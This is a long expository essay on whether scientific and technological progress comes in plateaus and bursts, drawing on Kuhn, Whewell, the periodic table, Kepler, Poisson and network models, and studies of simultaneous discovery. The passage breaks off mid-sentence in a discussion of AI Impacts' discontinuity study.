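# Punctuated progress in science and AI: plateaus, bursts of insight, and the growing effort behind breakthroughs

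## What is being claimed, and how can progress be measured?

Punctuated progress is the idea that science and technology alternate between long plateaus, when the best result in a field hardly improves despite many attempts, and bursts, when several advances arrive close together. In the usual account, findings accumulate during a plateau until someone has an insight that unifies them, and a burst follows. A related idea is that each breakthrough takes more researchers than the last, either because people make the easy discoveries first or because newcomers need longer to learn what others already know. Historians, economists, philosophers of science and, more recently, physicists with large datasets have debated both ideas. Both also apply to AI, since its own development may follow the pattern and it may eventually do some of the research.

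### Timing, size and cost

People who talk about punctuated progress often conflate three claims. The first is that advances come at uneven intervals, the second is that a few advances account for most of the total gain, and the third is that each advance takes more effort than the one before it.

Any of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a field makes ten equal advances in a century, five in the 1920s and five in the 1970s, because funding came in two waves. If each advance took about the same amount of work, only the timing is uneven. A second field, with a fixed staff, produces exactly one advance a year for ten years. The first nine raise performance by 1% each and the tenth doubles it. The timing is regular, but the tenth advance supplies more than nine-tenths of the gain. A third field improves by 2% every year but has to employ 5% more people each year to keep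 that up, so only the effort required is changing.

The essay *How can we increase the frequency of rare insights?* similarly argues that whether progress on an individual task comes suddenly is mostly independent of how hard the task is. Geometry homework is easy but needs a flash of insight, while some very hard work can be done through steady effort. So rising research costs are not evidence that progress comes in bursts, nor are sudden jumps evidence that ideas are running out.

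Timing and size are harder to separate in practice, since a long-run growth rate is the same whether the gain came in many small steps or one big one. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) measured the two separately, using about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked roughly the top 1% of products year by year and called a rise of more than about 26% a substantial advance. To measure timing, they counted how many years in a row had substantial advances, and 77.8% of these runs lasted a single year. To measure size, they took three-year windows that began with a substantial advance and found that the first year's gain supplied 79.3% of the improvement on average. This second figure is partly a result of the method, because choosing windows that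 begin with a large gain raises the first year's share.

### The yardsticks

The simplest way to measure progress is to decide which innovations were basic, date them and count how many fall in each year. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) uses a yearly count of this kind from 1764 to 1976. Such a count can show when innovations occurred but not how large they were, because it gives the steam engine and a minor chemical process the same weight. It also depends heavily on who drew up the list and on whether they dated an innovation by the idea, the working model or the first sale.

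Measuring progress by the best performance on a task avoids relying on someone's list of breakthroughs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, gathered 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, data-science contests and Formula 1 racing. They put the attempts at each task in order and marked every frontier record, an attempt that beat all earlier ones on the same measure. They tracked progress by number of attempts rather than by date. A thousand failed attempts can take a decade in one field and a few days in another, so a plateau that appears when progress is plotted one way may not appear when it is plotted the other. This method also needs a measure that stays the same for the whole period, and many measures have a ceiling. A test score that rises from 98% to 99% looks like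 a plateau, although the number of errors has halved.

Economists mostly measure progress by the growth of income or of output per worker, and these totals smooth out the jumps in single industries. Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, observed that technology's fairly stable contribution to total growth hides often highly discontinuous paths within single industries, where methods may barely change for decades or even centuries before a breakthrough. For example, if each of 100 industries makes one jump a decade on average, at random moments, the whole economy gets about ten jumps a year, give or take three, so total growth is fairly smooth.

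Citation patterns measure a work's influence on later research. Citation counts measure how often others cite the work, while the disruption index measures whether they cite it without also citing what it built on. Finally, researchers can ask experts which of two discoveries mattered more. This probably gets closest to what people mean by a breakthrough, but hindsight badly distorts the comparison because last year's discovery has had no time to prove important.

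### One history, several shapes

Even after a measure is chosen, the scale can change how progress looks. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 looks the same as a rise from 110 to 120. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a rise from 10 to 20 looks the same as a rise from 100 to 200.

In the United Kingdom, for example, income per head was about $4,100 in 1890 (in 1990 dollars) and grew by an average of 1.4% a year afterwards, according to *Long Term Growth and Technological Change* (Mokyr, 2003). The table applies that average rate to every year for a century and adds a hypothetical research workforce that starts at 1,000 people and grows by 4% a year.

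| Year | Income per head | Gain over the next year | Growth rate | Researchers (invented) | Growth rate per 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | $4,100 | $57 | 1.4% | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 1940 | $8,200 | $115 | 1.4% | 7,100 | 0.20% |
| 1990 | $16,500 | $231 | 1.4% | 50,500 | 0.03% |

Plotted on a linear scale, income accelerates, since the yearly gain quadruples. On a logarithmic scale it forms a straight line, and a chart of its growth rate is flat. The growth rate divided by the number of researchers, which economists call research productivity, falls by a factor of fifty. All of these describe the same series correctly, and people who disagree about whether progress is slowing are often using different measures.

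Which column is right depends on the question. For living standards, the growth rate is usually the sensible choice. To test whether ideas are getting harder to find, one has to divide by some measure of effort. On a linear scale, any steady exponential looks flat for a long time and then seems to take off, so a "plateau followed by a burst" can appear in data that contain neither. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line, but the line can't be extended back indefinitely. Running 1.4% annual growth backwards from 1890 gives an income of about $63 a year in 1590, which nobody could have lived on, so growth must have been slower for at least part of that period.

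### How much unevenness does luck produce?

Suppose breakthroughs arrive purely at random. They would still not arrive evenly. The standard model of random arrival is the Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant average rate and independently of each other, and Karsai and Jo (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, describe it as the usual reference for studying bursts. If λ is the average number of events in some period, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

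P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

If breakthroughs in a field occur at random, at a constant average rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years, the expected number in ten years is two (λ = 2), and the chance of having none is e^(−2), about 13.5%. That is also the chance that the gap after any given breakthrough lasts more than ten years. A century contains about twenty gaps, so two or three of them will probably exceed a decade. Because long gaps take up more time than short ones, about 40% of all years fall inside these gaps of more than a decade. About 18% of breakthroughs are followed by another within twelve months. A historian looking back on that century would see plateaus and bursts, and could no doubt suggest a reason for each, even though they all arose by chance.

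In this process, the chance of a breakthrough also doesn't depend on how much time has already passed. After ten years without one, the expected wait is still five more years, as it was on the first day, so the long gap doesn't mean that the field is stuck or that a breakthrough is due.

To support a claim of bursts, the data therefore have to depart from this baseline. One test compares the spread of the gaps with their average length. Karsai and Jo give a burstiness score, B = (σ − m) / (σ + m), where m is the mean gap and σ its standard deviation. Perfectly regular events score −1, Poisson events score 0, and extremely bursty events approach 1. With yearly counts, the equivalent sign is overdispersion, meaning the counts vary more than a Poisson process would produce. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, defined several versions of the hypothesis that basic innovations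 cluster in time and tested them against this kind of baseline. Only the weakest version, which required only overdispersion, survived. Overdispersion is enough to reject a constant rate, but it doesn't show that one innovation set off the next, because a rate that drifted for outside reasons, such as wars or funding, would also produce it.

The baseline also makes the component data somewhat weaker evidence of punctuated progress, because short episodes alone can't distinguish it from chance. If a substantial advance had an independent 22% chance of occurring in any year, about 78% of the runs of advance years would last one year, which is what M'Hamdi and Jeong found.

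Rising cost needs a baseline of its own. Imagine that every attempt at a problem is a draw from the same unchanging lottery. The nth attempt is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking so far, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. Ten attempts then bring 2.9 records on average, a hundred bring 5.2 and a thousand bring 7.5. The last 900 attempts yield about as many records as the 90 before them. Each record costs far more than the last, and yet nothing in the lottery has run out. The bar has simply gone up. At the other extreme, if every attempt had the same chance of beating the current best, records would pile up in proportion to attempts and the cost of each would stay level. Yin and Wang found that real records accumulate faster than in the lottery and more slowly than under a constant chance. So records do get more expensive in their data, though less steeply than blind search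 would make them. (Counting records leaves out how big each one is.)

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are far more common than they would be under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. Wealth has a heavy tail, with some people owning many thousands of times the average, while human height has a thin tail, and nobody is three times as tall as the average.

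Gaps in a Poisson process follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Barabási, in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, contrasted such gaps with those between a person's emails, where several messages go out in one sitting and a long silence follows. If the average gap is five years, a simple heavy-tailed formula for the chance that a gap exceeds t years is 1/(1 + t/5)². Gaps of under a year are then more common than in a Poisson process with the same average (31% against 18%), while gaps of more than ten years are slightly rarer (11% against 13.5%). The difference is much larger for very long gaps, with a chance of about 1 in 120 that a gap exceeds fifty years, against 1 in 22,000 for the Poisson process.

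This is a problem for historians, because the gaps that would settle the question are so rare that a field with twenty breakthroughs in a century will usually contain none. It is one reason to study millions of attempts, as Yin and Wang did. They report heavy-tailed waits between records in all nine domains, with most attempts falling inside a few very long plateaus.

The gains from individual advances can be heavy-tailed, as can the waiting times between them. If the distribution of gains has a heavy enough tail, a few advances will supply most of the total gain, however regularly advances arrive.

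### Where the word "punctuated" comes from

The word "punctuated" comes from the study of fossils. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Punctuated Equilibria* against the view that new species arise through the slow, even transformation of whole populations. Darwin had expected long series of intermediate forms and blamed their absence on gaps in the rock record. Eldredge and Gould answered that "many breaks in the fossil record are real". They proposed that a new species forms quickly in a small population cut off at the edge of its ancestors' range, where it leaves few fossils, and then changes little. They drew briefly on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, to explain why their colleagues had kept looking for gradual series. Supporters usually put the length of a punctuation at 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is quick in geological terms, so whether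 a change counts as a burst depends on the timescale.

Scholars of technology and organisations soon adopted the term. Mokyr (1990), in *Punctuated equilibria and technological progress*, applied it to economic history. In the same year, Anderson and Tushman reported that most technical progress in the cement, glass and minicomputer industries came in "eras of ferment", when rival designs compete after a technological break. How concentrated that makes progress depends on how many of the years those eras filled. But Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, found that revolutionary and non-revolutionary routes to transformation were both common in banking between 1975 and 1995. The essay *Punctuated equilibria theory of progress* warns that the idea, stated loosely, becomes the tautology that change happens when things change.

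Other fields borrowed the pattern of long plateaus and short bursts from biology, but each has had to find its own cause for it, since laboratories, for example, have no obvious counterpart to a small population isolated at the edge of its range. Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, stayed close to the biology and argued that the critical event is applying an existing technology to a new domain, without transforming the technology itself. Bak and Boettcher, in *Self-Organized Criticality and Punctuated Equilibria*, objected that the biological theory doesn't explain why systems as different as earthquakes and solar flares show the same pattern. They proposed chain reactions, in which one change unsettles its neighbours and sets off others. Neither mechanism requires an insight that makes sense of scattered findings, so the case that such insights cause bursts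 of progress has to come from the history of science.

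## How can one idea organise findings that took decades to gather?

In the usual account of a burst that follows an insight, researchers first collect findings that don't fit together. Some propose partial schemes, each of which covers a few findings and fails on the rest. Then someone finds a scheme that covers nearly all of them. The new scheme also has implications for things nobody has observed yet, so researchers know where to look and discoveries follow quickly. Without those implications, the scheme would solve one puzzle but wouldn't speed up research.

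### Whewell and Kuhn

The Cambridge polymath William Whewell gave an early account of the third step in 1840. He called it colligation, the mental act of joining separate facts by applying a concept that none of them contains. In one of his examples, the astronomer Johannes Kepler joined the recorded positions of Mars with the concept of an ellipse. Tycho Brahe, another astronomer, had known the same positions but had not recognised the curve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, Whewell thought the discoverer had to have a clear concept before applying it to data, so much of the history of science consists of people clarifying concepts.

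Whewell described invention as rapidly calling up many possibilities and selecting the right one. He thought other discoverers had made as many wrong guesses as Kepler, who was unusual in writing his down. To pass Whewell's tests, a scheme should predict things that nobody had observed and, ideally, explain facts of a different kind from those its author started with. He called such an explanation consilience. Newton developed his theory of gravitation from the motions of the moon and planets, but it also explained the slow drift in the direction of the Earth's axis.

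Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, put more weight on failure. He argued that researchers in a mature science work under a paradigm, an achievement that gives them model problems and solutions. They mostly do "normal science", solving puzzles within the paradigm. Some results, called anomalies, still don't fit after every attempt to explain them. If important anomalies persist, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis, in which they propose more and more versions of the old theory. A revolution occurs when a rival replaces the paradigm.

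One of Kuhn's examples is the chemistry of burning. Most eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston. After Joseph Black showed in 1756 that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) was distinct from ordinary air, chemists identified one gas after another and had to keep adjusting the phlogiston theory to fit the new gases. By the early 1770s, Kuhn wrote, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists studying gases. Metals also gained weight when roasted, although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. In Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory, they gained weight because they took up oxygen from the air.

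The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* describes Kuhn's revolutions as punctuating periods of stasis. The framework stays the same in those periods, but performance can keep improving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* calls Kuhn's normal science highly cumulative, so it need not look like a plateau in a chart of frontier records, and a burst in such a chart need not involve a revolution. Kuhn also argued that only someone who knows precisely what to expect can notice that something has gone wrong, and that normal science supplies the instruments and precision this requires.

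### The periodic table

Chemistry in the 1860s roughly followed the four steps. Chemists knew about sixty elements by then, and since the 1820s they had been finding small families among them. Johann Döbereiner noticed that in some groups of three similar elements, the middle one has about the average atomic weight of the other two. Chlorine (35.5) and iodine (127) average 81, and bromine weighs 80. Nobody could fit these families into one scheme, partly because chemists disagreed about the weights. Those who wrote water as HO gave oxygen a weight of 8, and those who wrote it as H₂O gave it 16.

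In September 1860, about 140 chemists met in Karlsruhe, Germany, to resolve this. They reached no binding agreement, but the Italian chemist Stanislao Cannizzaro argued for a consistent set of weights, and a colleague handed out his pamphlet explaining how to derive them. Cannizzaro's method relied on Amedeo Avogadro's 1811 hypothesis that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. Dmitri Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer both attended and later used the new weights.

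Partial schemes followed within a few years. Alexandre-Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois wound the elements around a cylinder in order of weight in 1862, Meyer published a table of 28 elements in 1864, and John Newlands announced in 1865 that properties repeat at every eighth element. Newlands left no gaps for undiscovered elements, so he had to put iron in the same family as oxygen and sulphur. Mendeleev's 1869 table included all 63 known elements, and he was willing to leave gaps and overrule measurements. He doubled the accepted weight of uranium from 120 to 240 (the modern figure is 238). In 1871 he described three of the missing elements in detail.

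| Mendeleev's name | Predicted atomic weight | Element and year of discovery | Modern atomic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | 68 | Gallium, 1875 | 69.7 |
| Eka-boron | 44 | Scandium, 1879 | 45.0 |
| Eka-silicon | 72 | Germanium, 1886 | 72.6 |

When Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran first measured the density of gallium, he got 4.7. Mendeleev, who had predicted about 5.9, suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq purified the sample, measured again and got 5.9.

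Predictions are rarely more successful than these, but the fourth step fits less well than it seems to. The discoverers of the three elements weren't using Mendeleev's predictions to search for them. Lecoq found gallium with a spectroscope while pursuing his own ideas, and Clemens Winkler found germanium because his analysis of a new silver ore kept leaving about 7% of it unaccounted for. The table did guide a search in the 1890s. Argon, which nobody had predicted, was discovered in 1894, and William Ramsay isolated helium the next year. The two gases suggested that a whole column was missing, so Ramsay and Morris Travers looked for the rest of it and found krypton, neon and xenon between late May and July 1898. This burst of discoveries came almost thirty years after Mendeleev's insight and also depended on new machines for liquefying air.

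Kuhn's sequence fits worse than Whewell's. No accepted theory of the elements was in crisis in the 1860s, and the new table kept the old families of elements. The table also worked before anyone knew why. Mendeleev placed tellurium before iodine because of their chemistry. Tellurium's measured atomic weight was higher than iodine's, so he assumed the measurement was wrong. It was right, but the order depends on the charge of the nucleus rather than on weight, as Henry Moseley established with X-rays in 1913.

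### From Copernicus to Kepler

Aristarchus of Samos put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC, but few astronomers followed him. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, from about AD 150, represented each planet's path with circles moving on circles. Nicolaus Copernicus moved the centre back to the Sun in 1543. This explained why planets sometimes seem to reverse direction, which happens when the Earth overtakes them or they overtake it. It also let him work out their relative distances. But he insisted on uniform circular motion, so he still needed many small extra circles, and his system was no easier to calculate with than Ptolemy's. Kuhn conceded that Ptolemy's predictions for the planets were as good as those of Copernicus.

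Kuhn thought astronomy was in crisis before Copernicus, and wrote that its complexity had been growing much faster than its accuracy. The historian Owen Gingerich disputed this in 1975. He had recalculated the standard medieval planetary tables and found that they were based on an almost unmodified Ptolemaic scheme, without the layers of added circles that the story of a crisis depends on.

The decisive data came after Copernicus. From 1576 to 1597 Tycho Brahe measured planetary positions from an island observatory in Denmark, with the naked eye, to within one or two arcminutes. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full moon is about thirty across.) Earlier astronomers had accepted errors of about ten. Kepler joined him in 1600 and started on Mars. His first model used a circular orbit and matched Tycho's directions to within about two arcminutes, but it put Mars at the wrong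 distances. When he corrected the distances, errors of eight arcminutes appeared. Kepler said he could never have noticed them with older data. He gave up the circle, tried an oval, and in 1605 reached the ellipse, which he published in 1609.

This case supports Kuhn's point that precision creates anomalies, but it fits the order of the four steps badly, because the Sun-centred scheme existed before the findings that made it convincing. Kepler had adopted the scheme as a student, years before he saw Tycho's data, and in 1596 he defended it with the mistaken argument that the five regular solids fitted between the planets' orbits. Progress was also slow afterwards. Galileo never accepted the ellipses. Kepler's tables, published in 1627, predicted Mercury's 1631 passage across the face of the Sun to well within half a degree, while the older tables missed by several degrees. Newton derived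 the ellipses from gravity in 1687, 144 years after Copernicus's book. That period looks like a burst on a plot of two thousand years of astronomy, but an astronomer living through it might well not have seen it that way.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill denied that Kepler had added anything to Tycho's data. He compared Kepler to a sailor who follows a coast all the way round and reports that it is an island. For Mill, *induction* meant inferring something new, and Kepler had only described the data. Whewell replied, according to *Whewell on Kepler on the Orbit of Mars*, that facts don't determine their own interpretation, and that treating the positions as points on one continuous, repeating path already went beyond them. Whewell seems to be right, because mathematicians had known about ellipses for some 1,800 years and Tycho had the positions for at least part of his life, so neither the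 curve nor the data was enough by itself.

### What changes when someone has an insight

Psychologists often describe insight as a change in how a person represents a problem. A standard example uses a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62? People can spend hours trying one arrangement after another. But no arrangement works, because every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. People who treat the problem as one about shapes ignore the colours, even though they can see them.

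Kepler made a similar change when he stopped asking which combination of circles would reproduce a planet's positions and asked what single curve the planet traces around the Sun. Mendeleev treated the elements as one sequence with a repeating pattern, where others had seen separate families. A gap in the table could then indicate an undiscovered element, and a weight that put an element in the wrong column could indicate that the weight was wrong.

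*Insight* (East and Ang, 2020) reviews how such changes happen. Graham Wallas proposed in 1926 that people prepare, let the problem incubate unconsciously, have the idea and then verify it. The psychologist Gary Klein later collected 120 insights outside the laboratory and found that few seemed to involve incubation, although about two-thirds of experiments on incubation point to some unconscious processing. He concluded that an insight may require people to gain new information, reappraise what they already know, or give some of it up. The last of these explains why preparation can get in the way. Rosalind Franklin had an X-ray photograph of DNA for ten months without recognising what it implied, because flawed earlier data had suggested that the molecule wasn't a helix.

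All of these cases come from looking back at successes. Nobody has a comparable collection of new representations that failed, such as Kepler's model of planetary orbits based on the regular solids, so we can't tell from these cases how often a new representation succeeds.

### A formal version

Network theory can describe more exactly how scattered findings come together. In this model, each finding is a point, and two points are linked when one finding bears on the other. Links are assumed to form at random. The average number of links per point is c, and S is the share of all points that belong to one large connected group, in which a chain of links joins any two points.

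A point lies outside the body only if none of its links leads into it. On average it has cS links to points inside, and with random links the chance of having none is e^(−cS). Since the share outside is 1 − S, this gives

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves the equation. When S is small the right-hand side is roughly cS, so if c is below 1 it is smaller than S and no other solution exists. Once c passes 1, a second solution appears and the large body comes into being. For a million findings the figures are:

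| Average links per finding (c) | Total links | Share in the largest body (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250,000 | close to 0 |
| 0.9 | 450,000 | close to 0 |
| 1.1 | 550,000 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 750,000 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 1,000,000 | 80% |

After the first 450,000 links, the field is still in fragments, and the largest holds perhaps one or two thousand findings. The next 100,000 links join about 176,000 findings into a single group. If researchers add links at a steady rate, an observer who tracks only the largest group sees a plateau followed by a burst.

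The network can cross the threshold without any insight, and the link that takes it across is no different from the others. We can model an insight as a new idea that creates many links at once, say 0.6 per finding. In a field where c is 0.9, the idea raises c to 1.5 and connects 58% of the findings, but in a field where c is 0.3, it raises c only to 0.9, which is still below the threshold, and hardly anything changes. In this model, a correct idea can come too early to be useful.

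The model has limits. Scientists don't link findings at random, and a chain of links between two findings doesn't mean that one law explains both. The model also has no counterpart to Kuhn's revolutions, in which researchers throw out some of the old links. And S rises continuously from zero rather than jumping, though the rise is steep just above the threshold, at about two percentage points for each 0.01 added to c.

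### Tests on real networks

The best-known tests use networks of people, with a link between two researchers who have written a paper together. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, built databases for eight fields, among them superstring theory, prion research and carbon nanotubes. In the successful fields, separate groups merged over time into one large component that contained most of the authors. Cold fusion, the discredited claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature, never made the transition despite hundreds of papers. (It was the only failed field in the sample.)

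*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) extended this to nine fields, from cosmic strings, with about 2,300 authors, to nanotechnology, with about 334,000. The transition came when authors averaged between 1.65 and 4.01 links each, above the random model's threshold of 1. Co-authorship explains at least some of the difference, because everyone on a paper is linked to everyone else on it. If each researcher wrote a single four-person paper, each would have three links, but the network would still consist of isolated groups of four.

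A broader sample gave weaker results. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used software to sort 189,000 papers in condensed matter physics into 50 topics. In 22 topics the collaboration network went through the whole sequence, from scattered groups through a loose, tree-like component to a dense one. In another 17 a large component formed but stayed loose. Some topics probably lacked a dense component because papers were missing from the data, since several experimental topics formed one in a fuller database. The result also depends on treating a collaboration as permanent. When Citron and Way let links expire after two or five years, the large component formed much more slowly or not at all.

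The start date of a dataset can also make a transition appear where none happened. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* points out that if the records begin in 1991, an already connected field looks fragmented at first and then seems to come together as its members publish again. This matters less for Bettencourt and colleagues, who tried to follow fields from their beginnings. *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (2010) reports that components can also break up. In two declining subjects, the large component practically disappeared once old links faded.

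None of this shows that connection causes discovery. Carbon nanotube research grew rapidly after one identifiable discovery, while quantum computing developed slowly, yet both fields made the transition. Researchers may well start collaborating because there is already something worth working on together.

Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The network structure of scientific revolutions*, came closer to the original idea by linking concepts. They took Wikipedia articles in subjects such as biophysics, connected them through the hyperlinks in their introductions, and dated each concept by the earliest year in its introduction or history section. They looked for gaps, such as a ring of connected concepts with no concept in the middle to join them all. Gaps closed sooner in the real networks than in randomly rewired ones or in a simulation where new concepts arose through small, aimless changes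 to old ones. Somewhat more Nobel prizes had also been awarded for concepts that opened or closed gaps.

Ju and colleagues looked for revolutions by dividing each network into clusters and counting how many concepts switched cluster each year. They concluded that the changes were gradual. But their typical subject went through a short period of much greater change before it settled down, which someone could reasonably cite as evidence of bursts. The data are also poorly suited to detecting revolutions, because the networks only ever gain concepts and show the links between them as Wikipedia's editors saw them in 2019. A theory like phlogiston, which once organised a whole science, appears with only the links a modern encyclopedia gives it.

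### Simultaneous discovery

If discoveries depend mainly on accumulated findings, several people should reach the same idea at about the same time, and they often do. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked in their title whether inventions are inevitable. Robert Merton later assembled 264 cases and Dean Simonton 1,434. The periodic table is one example, since at least five people published some version of it in the 1860s. Kuhn saw simultaneous discovery as a sign of how completely normal science prepares the way for its own overthrow.

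These lists can't show what fraction of discoveries are multiple, because their compilers went looking for multiples. They also don't show that discoveries are inevitable, because multiples can be common even when many possible discoveries are missed. Suppose many people work on each discovery that is ready to be made, and on average one of them succeeds. If successes are random and independent, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 37% of the possible discoveries are then made by no one, 37% by one person and 26% by two or more.

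Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this on a much larger scale. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that scored high on the disruption index. They counted papers with the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries, reasoning that these papers had all displaced the same earlier work. The number of papers per group had a heavy tail, which a single Poisson distribution can't produce. Merton's and Simonton's lists had heavy tails too. So some discoveries attract far more independent attempts than we would expect by chance, presumably because some problems are much readier to be solved than others.

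A weakness of the method is that two papers can displace the same source without reporting the same discovery. Li and colleagues give the structure of DNA as an example, saying that Franklin and Raymond Gosling arrived independently at the double helix that James Watson and Francis Crick described. But Watson and Crick drew on Franklin's photograph, as East and Ang note, so the two papers were hardly independent. Li and colleagues' other example is much better. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately showed in 1936 that some mathematical questions have no general method of solution.

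Ideas far ahead of their time show that individuals can see further than their contemporaries, but they mostly support accumulation as the explanation for the pace of a whole field. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900, when several botanists reported similar results within months of each other. Gottfried Leibniz and others criticised Newton's absolute space around 1700. According to Kuhn, their argument lapsed because they never connected it with any problem in applying Newton's theory, and it came back only in the late nineteenth century. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and geologists took about fifty years to accept it, partly because nobody could say what moved the continents. These ideas had little effect until other findings had caught up, as in the network with too few links.

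Accumulation doesn't explain ideas that came late as easily. East and Ang cite the bicycle, which didn't appear until 1817. The first one was mostly wood and had no pedals, so a good cartwright could have built it centuries earlier. They also repeat Klein's remark that many people had read Thomas Malthus on population but only Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace got natural selection from him. That slightly overstates how rare the idea was, because Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, had described natural selection in 1831 in the appendix to a book on timber for warships. Accumulation seems to be necessary for most large advances, and it makes the identity of the discoverer matter less, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice what the findings mean together.

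### Do revolutions only look sudden afterwards?

Many historians doubt that there were sudden changes to explain. Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield, writing about Copernicus in 1961, said that in science "thorough-going revolutions are just about out of the question". On close inspection, the supposed revolutionaries all relied heavily on their predecessors. Larry Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that a science's theories, methods and aims change one at a time. A historian who compares only the start and the end sees everything replaced at once. Kepler fits this description well, since he kept Copernicus's Sun at the centre, dropped his circular orbits and left the physics for Newton.

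Kuhn later accepted part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 1983 he acknowledged that change looks more revolutionary to a historian who jumps across centuries than it did to someone like Galileo, who moved in smaller steps.

His original book also contains the reply that hindsight can distort in the other direction. After a revolution, the winners write the textbooks and present the old work as leading smoothly to the new. In a later study of quantum theory, he argued that physicists had credited Max Planck's 1900 work with a break that Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest made about five years later. If he was right, the textbooks hid a revolution by attributing it to a fairly conservative calculation. This reply is awkward for anyone who wants to count revolutions, because their dates then depend on which historian one trusts.

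Punctuated progress is easier to defend as a claim about pace, without sudden breaks. Every step from Copernicus to Newton may have been small, but the steps came much closer together than in the thousand years before, and most historians agree that the rate of change rose. In the network model, too, the large body forms quickly even though every link is a small step. Toulmin and Laudan showed that no one tore down a science and rebuilt it overnight, but they did not settle whether small steps cluster more than chance would produce. Settling that requires dated lists of advances.

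## Do advances cluster in the historical record?

Dated records provide fairly good evidence that individual technologies improve in jumps. The evidence that advances in unrelated technologies arrive together is weaker and depends heavily on what counts as an advance.

### Steps within one technology

In M'Hamdi and Jeong's study of electronic components, most runs of substantial advances lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year brought nearly four-fifths of the gain, compared with a third under steady growth. A substantial advance is a rise of more than about 26% in the frontier, which is the highest level so far that only the top 1% of a year's products reached, so it never falls. They measured each rise from the most recent earlier year with at least 40 products on record. They found only 63 runs, which they call episodes.

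The choice of threshold makes only a modest difference, since between 72% and 83% of episodes last one year at any threshold from 12% to a doubling. But any threshold hides slow progress. A capability that improves by 10% every year never counts as an advance, although it doubles in a little over seven years. If two years are missing from the catalogue, the same steady growth shows up as a single jump of 33%. Yearly data also can't distinguish one big product launch from twelve months of small improvements. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge these problems and say that establishing a punctuated mechanism would require a comparison with models of smooth progress, which they haven't made.

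One-year episodes are also no evidence of clusters, since independent advances would mostly produce one-year runs too. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested the timing more directly by comparing the gaps between advances in a wider set of 204 capabilities with the gaps in randomly shuffled histories. The spread of the gaps differed from chance when they shuffled whole histories. When they shuffled only within eight-year blocks, which preserves slow changes in the rate, the difference was no longer clear after adjusting for the number of tests. Only 21 capabilities had at least two complete gaps, so the results are weak evidence for or against clustering.

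M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether market conditions could help predict advances, as they might if those conditions brought advances on. They fitted one forecasting model to the frontier's own history and another that added twenty measures of the surrounding products, such as their number, their typical specifications and the competition between manufacturers. When both models were tested on later years, from 2005 to 2023, the extra data made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. When the larger model gave a 30–40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. The catalogues contained no prices or sales figures and some years had very few advances, so better data might still give some warning.

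A popular theory holds that a technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures. In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported that performance in a sample of 14 technologies from four markets instead rose in several steps, separated by stretches of little improvement. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, in which a technology stays level for an irregular time and then rises by an irregular amount. Across 25 technologies, the model predicted performance better than smooth curves, including the steady doubling of Moore's law.

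Technologies with long average waits between advances also kept improving in large steps. That would fit the idea that something builds up during a plateau, but there is a more ordinary explanation too. As Sood and colleagues note, firms may hold back products to save on launch costs, and a longer wait gives them more time to improve the next one.

### Jumps worth a century

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers much longer histories than electronics catalogues, which span a few decades of one industry. Its subjects range from buildings and ships to explosives. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new attempt that reaches 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five, so it arrives 95 years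 early.

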